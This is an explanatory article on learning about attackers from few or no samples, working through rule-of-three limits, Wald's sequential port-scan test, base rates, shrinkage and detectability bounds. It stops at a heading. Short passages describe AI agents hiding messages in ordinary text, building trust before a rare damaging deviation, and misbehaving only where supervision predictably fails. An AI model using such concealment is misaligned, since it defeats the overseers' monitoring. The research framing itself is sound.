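# Few-shot and zero-shot learning against adversaries who limit what a defender observes

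## The problem of learning about an attacker who reveals little

Suppose a security team has intercepted three samples of network traffic from a new intruder and has to recognise the fourth. Ordinary machine learning fits a model to thousands or millions of labelled examples, and the usual remedy for a shortage is to collect more. The team can't do that, because the supply depends on the intruder. It needs *few-shot learning*, which means learning a new task or class from a handful of labelled examples, usually one to twenty. *Zero-shot learning* handles a new task or class with no examples of it, using a description or general prior training. Researchers developed both mainly on photographs and text that nobody was trying to spoil. It is less settled whether the methods still work when the examples come from an opponent who tries to keep them few or make them misleading.

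Real intrusion datasets can be nearly this thin. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Few-shot Multi-domain Knowledge Rearming for Context-aware Defence against Advanced Persistent Threats* that security agencies intercept only a limited number of samples of advanced persistent threats, which are slow, targeted break-ins by attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. Their example has five classes, made up of normal traffic and four attack stages from reconnaissance to data theft. It has at least 30,000 samples of normal traffic but at most 10 of data theft, the stage that does the damage.

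Some familiar scores, such as accuracy, are useless when attacks are this rare. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are attacks, is about one in 3,000 if we count only normal traffic and data theft. A program that labelled every record normal would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time and catch nothing. Li and colleagues cite an earlier few-shot intrusion detector with an accuracy of up to 99.62 per cent, but readers can't judge that figure without knowing how many of the test cases were attacks. The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, is often more informative. At a rate of 1 per cent, a detector checking 30,000 normal records and 10 thefts would raise 300 false alarms. Most published evaluations of defences for AI agents leave this rate out, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026),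 although a defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks but also flags 40 per cent of legitimate behaviour is of no practical use.

### Learning from three samples

One of the simplest few-shot methods compares averages. A trained model first turns each input into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that similar inputs have nearby embeddings. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the three intercepted samples have the embeddings (6, 2), (7, 3) and (8, 1), and three samples of ordinary traffic have (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). These six labelled samples are the *support set*, the examples the learner uses to learn the new task. Averaging each coordinate within each class gives (7, 2) for the intruder and (2, 2) for ordinary traffic.

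Now a new case arrives at (6, 4). It belongs to the *query set*, the new cases that a few-shot learner has to classify. Its distance to the intruder's average is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, and its distance to the ordinary average is √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5. The intruder's average is nearer, so the method labels the case an intrusion. In effect, the method draws a line halfway between the two averages, at 4.5 on the first coordinate, and labels every case to the right of it an intrusion.

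This calculation does not train the model on the intruder. It relies on the embedding to place the intruder's samples near one another and away from ordinary traffic, although the embedding was learned before anyone had seen the intruder. *Meta-learning* is one way to train such an embedding. The model trains on many past tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. In each round, the training program adapts the model to a past task's support set, measures its errors on that task's query set, and adjusts the model so that the next adaptation works better. Li and colleagues train this way, but while the two sets normally contain the same classes, they put the data-theft samples in the query set and all other stages in the support set, to push the model to handle a stage it has not just adapted to. *L2E* (2021) applies the same idea to games. Its base policy trains against opponents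 of many strengths and styles, and can then adjust to an unfamiliar opponent after a few interactions. In statistical terms, past tasks serve as a prior, which misleads the model when the new opponent resembles none of the old ones.

In *in-context learning*, the user places examples in a language model's prompt, and the model uses them without retraining or any other change to its weights. A defender might list past *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a language model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and hope that the model will resist the next one. But *CLaaS* (2026), which deals with attackers who try to talk a model out of its operator's rules, argues that examples of past attacks bring diminishing returns, because each new scenario combines rules in ways that the old examples may not cover.

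A method's *sample complexity* is the number of observations it needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. A method with low sample complexity may still need more than a handful of observations. The network defender in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), for example, is sample-efficient by the standards of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). After three days of live training, its losses were roughly half those of two competing learned methods given the same amount of training. An intruder who appears only three times provides far less data than that.

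### Three meanings of zero-shot

The word "zero-shot" covers at least three practices, and they fail in different ways.

Zero-shot learning can mean recognising a class from a description. If a bulletin describes the intruder's habits well enough for an analyst to place its average at (7, 2), the team can run the same nearest-average calculation without having intercepted anything. The accuracy of the result then depends on the bulletin. *Adversarial AI in Insurance* (2023) uses the term more loosely, for predicting any class that was absent from training, and counts data that an attacker has altered as such a class. This usage doesn't require a description of the alteration, so it is unclear what the model would base its prediction on.

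"Zero-shot" can also mean asking a pretrained model to do a task without giving it any examples, such as asking a general language model whether an email is a fraud. The model's training data may well have included thousands of fraudulent emails, so "zero" counts only the examples the user supplied. Sometimes a method called zero-shot is given data as well. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) includes a game of tag between agents who cannot see each other, and the method assumes 5,000 data points on each adversary at the time of play. "Zero" there seems to mean no further training, rather than no data.

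The remaining practice is *anomaly detection*, which models normal data and flags whatever departs from it. The team could flag everything more than 3 units from the ordinary average of (2, 2). The case at (6, 4) would trigger an alarm, but so would a harmless new backup program at (2, 6). *Learning About the Adversary* (Nadeem, Verwer and Yang, 2023) points out that upgrades and new features change what normal looks like, and the detector then raises false alarms until somebody retrains it. It also can't recognize a returning intruder, because it reports only that something is unusual.

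A *zero-day* vulnerability is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't had time to fix. The term is unrelated to "zero-shot", which describes a way of learning. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password uses no zero-day, yet may behave unlike anyone in the defender's records. Another may exploit a brand-new flaw and then move through the network in a way that a detector has encountered many times.

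### How an attacker keeps the data few or poor

In the simulated password-guessing attacks of *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025), the defender had a structural advantage because it could use request histories and patterns of network addresses to tell malicious traffic from harmless traffic. An attacker therefore has a reason to limit what the defender sees, and can do so in four main ways.

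An attacker can reveal little by acting rarely. Nadeem and colleagues observe that most network traffic records and most intrusion alerts reflect harmless behaviour. A patient intruder adds very little to the small malicious remainder. Acting rarely may slow the attack, but an attacker who needs to copy a database only once does not need to be active every day.

An attacker can also learn by training on a private copy of the defender's system, where the defender can't observe it. Schroeder de Witt, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, studied data from Locked Shields, a large annual cyber-defence exercise. The attacking team gets many details of the network and may infiltrate it ahead of time, while the defending team has limited access to a few of its machines. The researchers trained an attack program against a classifier built on the exercise's traffic, telling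 the program only whether each attempt had fooled the classifier. After a million training steps, the program succeeded 14.9 per cent of the time when limited to very small changes to the traffic, and 97.1 per cent of the time when the limit was ten times larger. Each of those steps would have given the defender a chance to notice something on a live system, but training on a private copy leaves no trace in the defender's records. Attackers can also train against a copy of their opponent. In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), attackers in competitive games trained alongside an imitation of their victim, and they generally did better than attackers trained by other methods even when the experimenters blanked out their view of the real victim. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based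 AI Agents*, most tests of AI agents use a fixed attack instead, and defences typically do worse once the attacker may probe the defended system and refine the attack.

An attacker can also imitate normal behaviour. *Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. In the two-number example, it takes only a shift from (6, 4) to (4, 2), which is closer to the ordinary average. Nadeem and colleagues describe an experiment in which altering less than 1 per cent of a malicious program's code fooled several leading classifiers. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues doubt that network traffic fits the common research assumption that an attacker wants the smallest change that works. Command messages are small compared with everything else on the network, and encryption, compression and freely available software let an attacker easily give them almost any statistical pattern.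 If they are right, samples of the old pattern are of little use for predicting the next one.

Finally, the attacker can choose what to show. An intruder might keep to one style of traffic for months and then switch to another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest this as a way to exploit neural networks' tendency to forget what they have not recently been trained on. The intruder might also tamper with the data from which a model learns, known as *poisoning*. Even an attacker with very little access can do harm. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), the adversary could write only to an input channel with no bearing on the task. It could not alter the environment or the rewards, or see the victim's actions, yet it heavily influenced how well the victim learned.

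### Why this is harder than a rare disease

Doctors may also have to learn about a rare disease from only three patients. Those patients may be unrepresentative, and the fourth may look different, but not as a deliberate response to what the doctors have learned to look for. Statisticians express part of this difference through *exchangeability*, the assumption that the order of observations carries no information, so that past cases represent future ones. This is often a fair approximation for patients, but an intruder can break it on purpose by waiting until the defender has settled on a rule and then acting outside it.

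Medicine has hidden cases too. Mild illness goes undiagnosed, so the recorded patients are sicker than the typical one. In security, however, what is missing depends on the attacker's skill. Nadeem and colleagues explain that a defender who reconstructs an attacker's behaviour from intrusion alerts can model only the actions that set off an alert. The team's three samples are therefore the ones that the intruder failed to hide, or didn't bother to hide, and it would be rash to assume they are typical.

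In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) studied the protection of natural resources, where a defender may see how an adversary responds to patrols at only a limited set of sites. The usual approach is to fit the most accurate model of the adversary and then plan the defence. They instead trained the model directly for the defender's expected payoff, and got better results when data were limited. Their method can make better use of a few observations, even of a thinking opponent, but it does not by itself address responses that the opponent has staged.

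### Enough data, and data the defender can trust

At a workshop in early 2023 funded by the US National Science Foundation, experts from universities, industry and government listed what they wanted machine learning to do for them, including detecting coordinated attacks that are low in volume and look innocent. According to Kallitsis, Ghahramani and colleagues (2023), in *Report for NSF Workshop on Community Research Infrastructure*, the experts attributed slow progress to a lack of reliably labelled data, which image and language processing have in plenty. They said security lacks such data partly because the companies that hold the data can't easily share them. The report also lists a need for ways to detect polluted data, a separate problem.

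Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describes two ways that AI agents interacting online can conceal an attack. They can hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, or build trust through harmless exchanges and save a rare, damaging deviation for a critical moment. He argues that some attacks may look benign over any finite period of observation. Others become visible only when somebody combines records from across the whole system, so an overseer who watches one agent at a time would miss them. He calls for limits on permissions and resources that would bound the damage even where detection fails.

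There are therefore two questions to settle about the evidence on few-shot and zero-shot defence. The first is whether there are enough data, which is a concern even if every observation is honest. *SHERLOC* (2026) tries to infer an unknown attacker's characteristics from observed attacks, finds that exact recovery has limits, and looks instead for hypothetical attackers who would have behaved consistently with what the defender saw. Testers also face a shortage of data. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark that sets language-model attackers on language-model defenders, ran only five trials per pairing and scenario in most matches involving leading models. It lists among its limitations that the absence of a successful attack in so few trials does not guarantee robustness.

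The defender's samples may also be false. Suppose the intruder staged one of the three earlier samples, putting it at (14, 1) instead of (8, 1). The intruder's average moves from (7, 2) to (9, 2), and the dividing line moves from 4.5 to 5.5. A real attack at (5, 2), which the defender would have caught with genuine samples, now passes as ordinary traffic. Among 300 samples with the same average, one such decoy would have moved the line by only 0.01, so each false sample does more damage when data is scarce. Later experiments do poison support sets in this way. A larger sample doesn't help if the intruder staged all of it, because 300 decoys would only make the defender more confident in the wrong average. Digital signatures and tamper-evident logs don't solve the problem either. Schroeder de Witt notes that they can establish the history of a piece of data without showing that it was accurate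 when it entered the system.

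## Classical statistics on what a few observations can show

Statisticians worked out much of what a few observations can show long before neural networks existed. Four of their results apply directly to the security team with three samples. They address how common attacks could be if the team has seen none, how soon accumulating evidence justifies an accusation, how likely an alarm is to be correct when attacks are rare, and how much past cases should influence the interpretation of a new one. The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on assumptions that an attacker can often violate.

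### No attacks in 300 cases

Suppose a team inspects 300 login records and finds no attacks. Estimating the attack rate as zero would be far too confident, but the team can calculate how high the rate could be before a clean result became very surprising. If a share p of all logins are attacks, and the records are independent, the chance of finding none in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 records, that is 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such samples would contain no attacks.

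This is the *rule of three*, which has a long history in medicine, where small trials often show no cases of a feared side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that zero events do not imply zero risk.

The rule of three becomes less accurate as samples shrink. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, gives exact 95 per cent upper limits of 13.9 per cent for no events in 20 cases and 5.4 per cent for none in 54, where the rule of three gives 15 and 5.6. For three clean records the exact limit is 63 per cent, so the team could not rule out that most logins are attacks. If a detector has caught three attacks out of three, the same calculation shows only that its detection rate is above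 37 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of language models. A tester who wants less than a 5 per cent chance of passing a model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time needs 299 clean trials. Clean trials are much weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur calculates how far 520 clean prompts shift the odds between a given rate of misbehaviour and half that rate. They shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 when comparing 1 per cent with 0.5 per cent, but only 1.3 when comparing 0.1 per cent with 0.05 per cent. Once the higher rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

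A tester can learn far more from each attempt by provoking the behaviour than by waiting for it. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a procedure draws harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attempt with it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful output, at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A procedure that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

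The rule of three assumes that the inspector recognises every attack in the records examined. If the inspector recognises only one in ten, 300 clean records put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the rate of recognisable attacks and 10 per cent on the rate of all attacks. Nobody knows the recognition rate for an intruder whose methods are new, and there are theorems on how far a good disguise can lower it.

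The inspected records must also represent the ones the team cares about. If the team picks its 300 records at random from a month's logs, an intruder can't avoid inspection by timing its activity, because it doesn't know which records the team will open. The limit then holds for that month but does not carry over to the next, since an intruder may wait until the audit ends.

A related calculation estimates the chance that the next attack will be of a kind nobody has seen, which is close to the problem zero-shot learning tries to solve. A standard method, the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the number of cases. If 300 recorded attacks include six kinds that each appeared once, the chance is about 2 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance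 that stays valid after every new case, so a tester may stop at any point. The simulations draw 3,000 sessions at random from a set of 4,961, and repeat this 1,000 times. The experimenters have the whole set, so they can compute the true chance of an unseen failure and check the limit against it. But attackers don't choose their methods at random from a fixed set. An intruder with a new method can keep using old ones until the new one is worth revealing, and every repeat of an old method lowers the defender's estimate.

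### Estimating rates too low to sample

An upper limit of 1 per cent is too high to reassure anyone whose system handles millions of requests. If each request has one chance in 100,000 of causing a serious failure, then 100,000 requests have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate takes 300,000 tests without a failure. Several groups have looked for ways to estimate very low rates in language models with fewer tests. Unlike the team with three samples, they can run the system they are studying as often as their budget allows.

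In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs or outputs from a distorted distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If a tester makes the dangerous inputs 100,000 times more common than in normal use, and 10 of 100 tests fail, the estimated rate in normal use is 0.1 divided by 100,000, or one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) distorts the model instead, creating an unsafe version that is similar to the original but produces harmful outputs more readily. This allows estimates of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. Five hundred ordinary samples with no failures would only put the rate below 60 in 10,000.

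Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random text would make each of three small language models produce a particular next token (a word or fragment of a word). They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, usually too few for the token to appear even once.

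Importance sampling did best. The main alternative, which did better than plain sampling, splits the model's internal state on each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent, so that 65,000 runs yield about four billion synthetic ones. Wu and Hilton still think such methods are worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the failure, and that can be impossible in practice. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

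*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found problems with both approaches for the rarest failures. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input and estimates the probability as zero. Recombination tends to overestimate, because parts that are uncorrelated can still depend on each other. The paper's alternative estimates the chance of getting partway to the failure, then the chance of getting further from there, and multiplies the results. For example, five stages with a one-in-ten chance each give an overall chance of one in 100,000. This method beat recombination on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could win because it erred on the high side.

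In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated instead. Even a query that a model nearly always refuses may get a harmful answer once in many attempts, and a tester can estimate this *elicitation probability* before any failure appears in ordinary testing. The most dangerous query in a large set will usually be worse than the most dangerous in a small one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities, after a logarithmic transformation, rise in nearly a straight line with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it.

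The main tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For forecasts of the most dangerous query, across all the sizes tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than the extremes. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but 900 queries with no harmful response would not on their own support any forecast for the 90,000th.

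These methods all start from a distribution of inputs specified by the tester, which an attacker need not follow. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of severe resource consumption in twelve models and finds that this chance varies substantially with the distribution of prompts. A failure rate of one in a billion is almost irrelevant when an attacker can search for the worst input, because a single successful input may be enough.

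Such estimates would still be useful because small tests would miss very rare misbehavior. According to *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, an AI system trying to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input the system could meet in use. That would protect the estimate against an unexpected choice of input, if anyone could build the distribution and estimate the resulting tiny probabilities well.

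### Four failed connections

The rule of three applies when the defender has seen no events at all. When evidence does arrive, it often comes piece by piece, and waiting for more gives the attacker time to work. Abraham Wald's *sequential test*, from the 1940s, updates a running score after each observation and stops as soon as the score is decisive.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) used sequential hypothesis testing to detect port scans, in which someone tries many addresses on a network to find machines worth attacking (*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*). A scanner usually doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most attempts fail, while most legitimate visitors connect to machines that exist. Jung and colleagues assumed that a legitimate visitor's attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and a scanner's 20 per cent.

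The running score is the probability of the visitor's record if it came from a scanner, divided by its probability if it came from a harmless visitor. The score starts at 1. A failure has a probability of 0.8 from a scanner and 0.2 from a harmless visitor, so each failure multiplies the score by 4 and each success divides it by 4. The stopping points depend on the error rates the operator will accept. For a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the program declares a scanner when the score reaches 0.99/0.01 = 99, and a harmless visitor when it falls to 1/99. Three straight failures raise the score to 64, and a fourth raises it to 256, which is enough to declare a scanner.

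This keeps false alarms down because any record that ends at or above 99 is at least 99 times as probable from a scanner as from a harmless visitor. The share of harmless visitors who ever reach the threshold therefore can't exceed 1/99 of the share of scanners who do. Real scanners occasionally succeed, so detecting one takes a little more than four attempts. The formula predicts an average of 5.4, or 11.8 if the scanner succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

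Jung and colleagues tested the program on two 24-hour records of network traffic. One came from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with about 6,000 machines and 15.6 million incoming connections, and the other from the International Computer Science Institute, with about 200 machines and 161,000 incoming connections. They compared the program with Bro and Snort, two established intrusion detectors that counted how many addresses a visitor had tried. The results below are for the Berkeley laboratory and exclude worms and some other known attacks.

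| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Scanners caught | Average addresses tried before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 96.3% | 96.0% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 100% | 15.0% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 61.5% | 12.6% | 14.1 |

At the smaller site, the sequential test caught 99.2 per cent of scanners, while the other two caught 2.9 per cent each. None raised a false alarm. In the full Berkeley results, the sequential test wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless visitors, close to the 1 per cent that the operator had allowed. Twenty-nine of the 33 were web crawlers, which do scan, or proxies.

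The detection figures somewhat overstate the sequential test's advantage over the other methods. Nobody had a reliable list of scanners, so Jung and colleagues counted a visitor as a suspected scanner if at least 80 per cent of the addresses it tried had failed. The sequential test also looks for failures, so they call this reasoning "nearly circular". The test caught every scanner that Bro had flagged independently, after about a fifth as many attempts, so the evidence that it is faster is stronger than the evidence that it catches more scanners.

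An attacker can also avoid the test by trying only a few addresses. With these settings the test needs at least four attempts, so the evaluation left out everyone who had tried fewer than four addresses. At the Berkeley laboratory, only 692 of the 54,921 visitors with suspiciously high failure rates had tried enough addresses to be tested. Acting slowly doesn't help the attacker, because the test counts attempts and ignores the time between them. Snort's default rule, by contrast, flagged visitors who tried five addresses within 60 seconds, so anyone slower could evade it.

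The test assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently and with the same probability. An attacker who knows a few working servers can visit them between probes, so that each success cancels a failure. A scanner who strictly alternates between the two never reaches either threshold. Splitting the scan among many source addresses also works, because the program scores each address separately. An attacker can also forge source addresses, which makes innocent machines look like scanners and may get them blocked. The Berkeley operators guarded against this with a list of important outside machines that they would never block.

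Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, are more optimistic about the defender's chances against evasion, because a scan's purpose is to find out which machines respond. They see a difficulty in networks where machines and services come and go. Their point about evasion seems right for an intruder sweeping a network blindly, but one who already has a partial map, as the attacking team in the Locked Shields exercise did, may have no reason to sweep.

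### One real alarm in a thousand

Wald's ratio compares two explanations of a visitor's behaviour but leaves out how common scanners are. This hardly mattered at the Berkeley laboratory, because 14,103 of the 16,914 visitors who tried at least four addresses counted as hostile. Most kinds of attack are much rarer, so a test with the same 99 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-positive rate would produce mostly false alarms.

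*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits an intrusion detector. Axelsson introduces the problem with a medical example. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99 per cent of the time for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

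Now suppose that one case in 100,000 is an attack. Ten million cases contain 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 99,999 false alarms by flagging 1 per cent of the 9,999,900 harmless cases, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Perfect detection would add one real alarm. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms would then be real.

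A defender can measure the false-positive rate without seeing any attacks, because harmless cases are plentiful. By the rule of three, 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. The detection rate is harder to measure because the defender needs examples of attacks. This favours methods that need many examples of normal behaviour and few of anything else, provided that normal behaviour doesn't change.

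Repeated evidence can overcome a low base rate quickly. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.01, or 99. Starting from odds of 1 to 99,999, one alarm brings them to about 1 to 1,010, a second to about 1 to 10, and a third to nearly 10 to 1. Three alarms are therefore enough to make an attack more likely than not if they are independent, but alarms about the same visitor seldom are. A harmless backup program that looks suspicious today will probably look suspicious tomorrow for the same reason, so the second alarm adds very little evidence.

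An attacker can change the numbers that go into Bayes' theorem. A detection rate of 99 per cent describes only the attacks used to measure it. If an intruder imitates ordinary traffic so well that the detector flags both 1 per cent of the time, an alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 1, leaving them unchanged. An attacker can also generate harmless but unusual activity to raise the number of false alarms, in the hope that tired analysts will dismiss the real alarm.

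### Borrowing from past attackers

Past cases give a defender a base rate, and they can also help describe a new attacker. Suppose that on the first of the two embedding coordinates from the earlier example, the averages of known intruders centre on 5 with a variance of 1. Individual samples from any one intruder scatter around that intruder's own average with a variance of 4. A new intruder's only sample is at 10.

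The defender could take the sample at face value and estimate the new intruder's average as 10, or ignore it and say 5. The best estimate lies between the two. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the weight on the average of k observations is

k / (k + noise variance / prior variance).

The variance ratio here is 4, so one observation gets a weight of 0.2, and the estimate is 6. Three observations averaging 10 would get a weight of 3/7 and an estimate of about 7.1, and sixteen with the same average would get a weight of 0.8 and an estimate of 9. Pulling an estimate towards the average of past cases is called *shrinkage*, and it helps most when data are scarce. In this example, a defender with one sample has an expected squared error of 4 if it relies on the sample alone, 1 if it ignores the sample, and 0.8 if it uses the weighted estimate.

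The calculation needs the centre and spread of past intruders, which have to be estimated from data. In the 1950s Herbert Robbins proposed estimating such quantities from many similar problems at once, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. One of his formulas predicts counts of random events. For cases that had x events this year, it estimates next year's count by multiplying x + 1 by the number of cases with x + 1 events and dividing by the number with x. If 600 accounts had no security alerts this year and 120 had exactly one, the estimate for an account with no alerts is 120/600, or 0.2 alerts next year. An estimate based only on that account's own record would be zero, so the correction comes entirely from other accounts.

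Willard James and Charles Stein showed in 1961 that shrinkage can help without any assumption about how the true averages are distributed. Suppose a defender has one sample from each of ten intruders, with a known noise variance of 4. If the squared distances of the samples from a reference point add up to 40, the James–Stein formula multiplies each distance by 1 − (10 − 2) × 4/40, or 0.2. For three or more averages, the formula gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw samples, wherever the true averages lie.

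That guarantee holds even if opponents chose their averages deliberately, which makes it stronger in an adversarial setting than it looks. But it covers only the total error, so the estimate for a very unusual intruder may get worse even as estimates for typical ones improve. The unusual intruder may be the one the defender most needs to recognise. The guarantee also assumes that opponents haven't manipulated the noise, so it doesn't protect against staged samples.

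Meta-learning does something similar on a larger scale. A popular method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), looks for a starting point for a neural network from which a few gradient steps (small corrections) should be enough to learn a new task. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) reformulates MAML as statistical inference in a model whose tasks share a set of parameters. The connection between the two fields dates back to at least 2000, when Heskes published "Empirical Bayes for learning to learn", which is cited in *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference For Prediction* (2018).

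In the one-number example, let the learned starting point be 5, and let each step cover 20 per cent of the remaining distance to the data. With one sample at 10, a single step reaches 6, the same estimate that the shrinkage formula gives. The starting point corresponds to the prior's centre, and the size and number of steps determine how much weight the new data get. In a deep network the match is only approximate. It is also closest when the number of examples is fixed, because a step covers the same fraction of the distance whether the data consist of one sample or sixteen, while the formula would give sixteen much more weight. With these qualifications, training on past tasks amounts to learning a prior, and theorems on shared representations address how much data such training can save.

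All of this assumes that the new intruder comes from the same population as the old ones, which is exchangeability applied to whole attackers instead of single observations. Suppose an intruder's true average is 15, far outside the usual range. Three honest samples averaging 15 give an estimate of 9.3. Sixteen such samples raise it to 13, and a hundred raise it to 14.6. A defender who keeps collecting honest data will eventually overcome a bad prior, but an intruder who appears only three times won't provide enough data to do so.

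The same prior also helps when the data are false. The decoy in the earlier example moved the average of three samples by 2, but with a variance ratio of 4, it moves the shrunken estimate by only about 0.9. A stronger prior would reduce the damage further but make the defender slower to recognise a truly new intruder. The formula doesn't determine how strong the prior should be when the defender doesn't know whether a strange sample is a decoy or the first sign of someone new. A prior based on past cases may be no safer if an attacker helped to create them, and a distorted prior would affect the estimate for every later intruder.

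## Theorems on attacks too rare or too well disguised to detect

A prior can supply information that a small sample lacks, but no method can detect attacks that make no difference to the records. If attacks are rare enough and look enough like ordinary events, a log that contains them is almost the same as one that doesn't. Statisticians can calculate how close the two logs are, which limits how well any test can detect the attacks. The limit holds even for a defender who knows exactly how the attacker behaves, so it also holds for a few-shot learner, which has to estimate that behavior from a few samples.

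### One hundred attacks in a million events

Let P be the probability distribution of harmless events and Q that of attacks. A defender has a log of n independent events and must decide whether every event came from P, or whether each had a small chance e of being an attack and so came from the mixture (1 − e)P + eQ.

The *total variation distance* between two explanations is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no log is possible under both. For any test, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing the attacks is at least 1 minus this distance, a standard inequality that appears in *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026). Guessing by coin toss gives a total of exactly 1, so no test does much better than guessing when the distance is close to 0.

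Total variation is awkward to calculate for a million events, so statisticians often bound it with the *chi-square distance*. The chi-square distance from P to Q, which we can call D, is the average of (Q/P − 1)² over harmless events, where Q/P is an event's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. For the mixture, this ratio becomes 1 − e + eQ/P, and subtracting 1 leaves e(Q/P − 1). Squaring that gives e²(Q/P − 1)², so the mixture's distance from P is e²D. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, this distance is 100 million times smaller than D.

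Over n independent events, the distance grows to (1 + e²D)ⁿ − 1, which is about ne²D when that number is small. Total variation is at most half the square root of the chi-square distance, an inequality that *Robust Testing in High-Dimensional Sparse Models* (2022) uses for the same purpose. Putting these together gives

total variation ≤ ½ √((1 + e²D)ⁿ − 1) ≈ ½ √(ne²D).

Suppose half of harmless connections use encryption, every attack does, and the two are otherwise alike. The ratio Q/P is 2 for encrypted connections and 0 for the rest, so (Q/P − 1)² is 1 in both cases and D is 1. With a million events and about 100 attacks, ne²D is 0.01, and the total variation distance is at most about 0.05. A test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would therefore miss the attacks at least 90 per cent of the time.

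Counting encrypted connections shows why. A million harmless events contain about 500,000 of them, but the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of 500. A hundred attacks raise the expected count by only 50, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation.

Detection starts to become possible when ne²D is around 1. In this example, that takes about 1,000 attacks in a million events or 10,000 in 100 million. The number of attacks that can go unnoticed grows only with the square root of the number of events, so a longer log helps the defender, but slowly.

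The theorem also assumes that the defender knows P exactly, which makes detection look easier than it is in practice. If a software update raises the share of harmless connections using encryption from 50 to 50.1 per cent, the count rises by 1,000, which is 20 times the effect of the 100 attacks. But the theorem treats events as independent, whereas real attacks often come in related sequences. A defender who can link the steps of one intrusion may find the sequence much stranger than any single step. The formula still applies if each sequence counts as one event, but with different values of n, e and D.

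### When five attacks are enough

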